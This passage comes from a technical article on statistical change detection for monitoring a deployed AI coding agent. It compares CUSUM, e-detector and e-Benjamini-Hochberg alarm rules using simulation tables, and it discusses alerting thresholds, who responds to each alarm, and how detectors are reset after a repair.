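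In the nine-day run, evidence of 880 is too weak for a report. If the decline continued at one standard deviation, the evidence would grow by a factor of about $e^{0.5}$ a day. Longer runs were not tested, but at that rate the evidence would reach 4,000 after about three more days and 20,000 after about six. A signal can be reported at 4,000 if four others have also reached that level, or at 20,000 on its own. The plain CUSUM had already raised an alarm, but 20 such detectors would together raise a false alarm about every 46 days.

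### Simulations of the method

Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 independent streams for 400 steps with an error budget of 5%. In some runs nothing changed, and in others 50 streams shifted by half a standard deviation at step 101. The table shows the share of unchanged runs with at least one false report and the average time needed to identify 80% of the changed streams at once.

| Method | False report when nothing changed | Steps to identify 80% of the changes |
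|---|---|---|
| E-Benjamini-Hochberg rule | 3.1% | 77 |
| Same strict threshold for every stream | 3.1% | 112 |
| Separate detectors, no correction for their number | 97% | 68 |
| E-Benjamini-Hochberg with a threshold that rises over time | 5.9% | 68 |

The e-Benjamini-Hochberg rule keeps most of the speed of uncorrected detectors with very few of their false alarms. SHEREF, the rule with a rising threshold, is faster still and makes only slightly more false reports. Its guarantee covers fixed reporting times, not the first alarm, but an operator who always reports on a schedule might reasonably prefer it. When only ten streams changed, the e-Benjamini-Hochberg rule's advantage over the strict threshold was smaller, at 85 steps compared with 104.

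The first report also tends to be very incomplete. It came about 29 steps after the change and listed, on average, two of the 50 changed streams. An engineer should not assume that the signals missing from the first report are healthy.

The simulations are easier than monitoring a live system. In these runs the detectors used the correct shift size and the correct distribution of normal values, and each observation was independent of earlier ones. Further tests with heavy-tailed noise, correlated streams and counts that depended on the previous count ranked the e-Benjamini-Hochberg rule and the strict threshold in the same order. In all of these tests, the researchers knew enough about normal behaviour to construct fair factors, whereas an operator has to estimate it from a baseline period.

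### The cost of naming the signal

Detecting that something has changed is easier than identifying what changed. Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared their rule with methods that raise one alarm for the whole system, including Sum-CUSUM, which adds up the CUSUM values of all the streams. The comparison used 50 streams, shifts of 0.4 standard deviations and thresholds set for an ARL of about 1,000 steps.

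| Streams that changed | Delay to first alarm: e-Benjamini-Hochberg | Delay: Sum-CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 50 | 44 steps | 37 steps |
| 25 of 50 | 27 steps | 8 steps |

Identifying the changed streams more than triples the detection delay when half the streams change, but increases it by less than a fifth when five change. A global detector can combine weak evidence from 25 streams. A method that identifies individual streams can't do this as freely, because evidence that 24 streams have changed doesn't show that the 25th has.

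The ARL alone is a poor basis for choosing a detector. In the same comparison, two of the global methods raised a false alarm in the first 100 steps about 9% of the time, while the e-Benjamini-Hochberg rule, which had a similar ARL, did so 2.6% of the time.

### Competing criteria

Halme and Koivunen's review covers several other ways to define a good alarm for many streams.

| Criterion | What it limits | Main drawback |
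|---|---|---|
| ARL of each stream | False alarms per stream | Total false alarms grow with the number of streams |
| False discovery rate, averaged over assumed change times | Share of reports that are false | Depends on the assumptions about when changes happen |
| Worst-case false discovery rate | The same share, whenever changes happen | Late changes take a long time to detect |
| Error over patience | False share divided by expected monitoring time | The limit weakens as monitoring goes on |
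| False non-discovery rate | Share of unreported streams that have in fact changed | Says nothing about false alarms |

If each of 20 signals has an average run length (ARL) of 1,000 days between false alarms, the operator gets a false alarm about every 50 days.

Methods that assume when changes happen can detect them quickly, but a wrong assumption can cause many false alarms. Lu, Chen and Li (2022) developed such a method in *Optimal Parallel Sequential Change Detection under Generalized Performance Measures*. Dandapanthula and Ramdas ran it assuming that half the streams would eventually change. On average, 3.8% of the streams in its first report were false alarms when that assumption was true, compared with 95% when nothing changed. Operators rarely know how often their agent will decline, so they are likely to get this assumption wrong.

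Lu and colleagues' procedure also switches a stream off permanently once it reports a change in that stream. That suits one of their examples, a leaked exam question, but a monitoring signal has to go back into use after a repair.

Controlling the false non-discovery rate is still worth considering because it limits missed declines. If the operator reports five of 20 signals and three of the other 15 have also changed, 20% of the unreported signals are misses. *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates* (Bartroff and Song, 2013) limits both this rate and the false discovery rate by ending the test on each data stream once there is enough evidence to decide either way. The method was built for questions with a final answer, such as whether a drug has a side effect, but an operator can't establish that a coding agent will never get worse.

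### One alarm or several

A single global alarm suits decisions about the whole system, such as whether to halt a release. Dandapanthula and Ramdas also give a rule for this, which raises an alarm when the e-detectors add up to at least $K/\alpha$, or 20,000 in the example. It is never slower than the e-Benjamini-Hochberg rule, because any e-detectors that trigger that rule add up to at least $K/\alpha$, as five signals with 4,000 each do. Separate alarms make more sense when different signals require different people or repairs.

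An operator can use both by splitting the error budget between them. Giving each one half doubles the thresholds, which adds about log(2)/0.5, or 1.4 days, to the detection of a one-standard-deviation decline. Watching 100 signals instead of 20 would add about three days to the detection of a lone change. Extra signals add only a modest delay when the detectors accumulate evidence. The larger burden is that someone has to understand every signal that might raise an alarm.

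### Who receives the alarm and what they do

Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide for teams that run online services, judges an alarm rule by its precision, recall, detection time and reset time (how long the alarm continues after someone has fixed the problem). Google's *How to alert on SLOs* warns that no rule can perfect all four without overwhelming people with alerts, most of which they can't act on.

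Google uses a different kind of error budget, the number of failures a service may have in a month. According to Private DevOps' *alerts that wake a human*, for a service that promises 99.9% success over 30 days, Google recommends calling an engineer at once if errors run at 14.4 times the permitted rate over an hour, or six times that rate over six hours. Errors at the permitted rate over three days only open a ticket. Each rule also checks a shorter recent window, so that the alarm stops soon after the repair.

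The split between urgent calls and tickets also works for AI quality, but with different thresholds. If the operator allows 20% of coding sessions to be bad, even an agent that fails every session reaches only five times the permitted rate, which is too low to trigger either urgent rule. A gradual decline also takes days or weeks to detect, so there is little benefit in waking someone at night to report it.

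*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats monitoring of deployed language models as a problem of this kind and lists possible responses to an alarm: recalibrating, falling back to another system, auditing, human review and suspending a feature. The coding agent's operator might assign these responses as follows.

| Alarm | Who receives it | Response |
|---|---|---|
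| A symptom that is almost always absent, such as Thai characters in English answers | The release software, then the engineer on call | Return to the previous version automatically |
| Global alarm across all signals | The engineer on call, during working hours | Pause releases, rerun the fixed tasks and label a random sample of sessions |
| One named signal | The team responsible for that part of the agent | Read 20 of the sessions it flags within two days |
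| A change in an exploratory metric | Nobody immediately, since it goes on a weekly list | Consider validating the metric |

Only the first response is automatic, because its alarm is very unlikely to be false and the symptom itself indicates a fault. The other responses start with a check, because a change in workload might have caused a global alarm.

The operator also has to reset the detector after a repair. A CUSUM that has climbed to 12 falls by only about 0.5 a day after the repair, so it would stay above its threshold of 5 for another two weeks. Restarting it at zero solves this, and restarting it at half the threshold also detects a failed repair sooner. In *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this head start cuts the delay for a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 observations to 6.4 and shortens the ARL only from 465 to 430.

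An alarm sometimes reveals a harmless change, such as a new model that works differently but just as well. Xie notes that guarantees based on the old behaviour may then need rebuilding, which for a monitoring signal means setting a new baseline. But an operator who does this after every alarm will accept a slow decline one step at a time. If untested endings rose by one standard deviation five times and the operator accepted each new level as normal, their share would go from 30% to about 43%. By the relationship measured during selection, bad sessions would have risen from 20% to about 47%. The operator can prevent this by labelling a fresh sample of sessions before accepting a new baseline, or by keeping one detector that always compares the agent with the original baseline.
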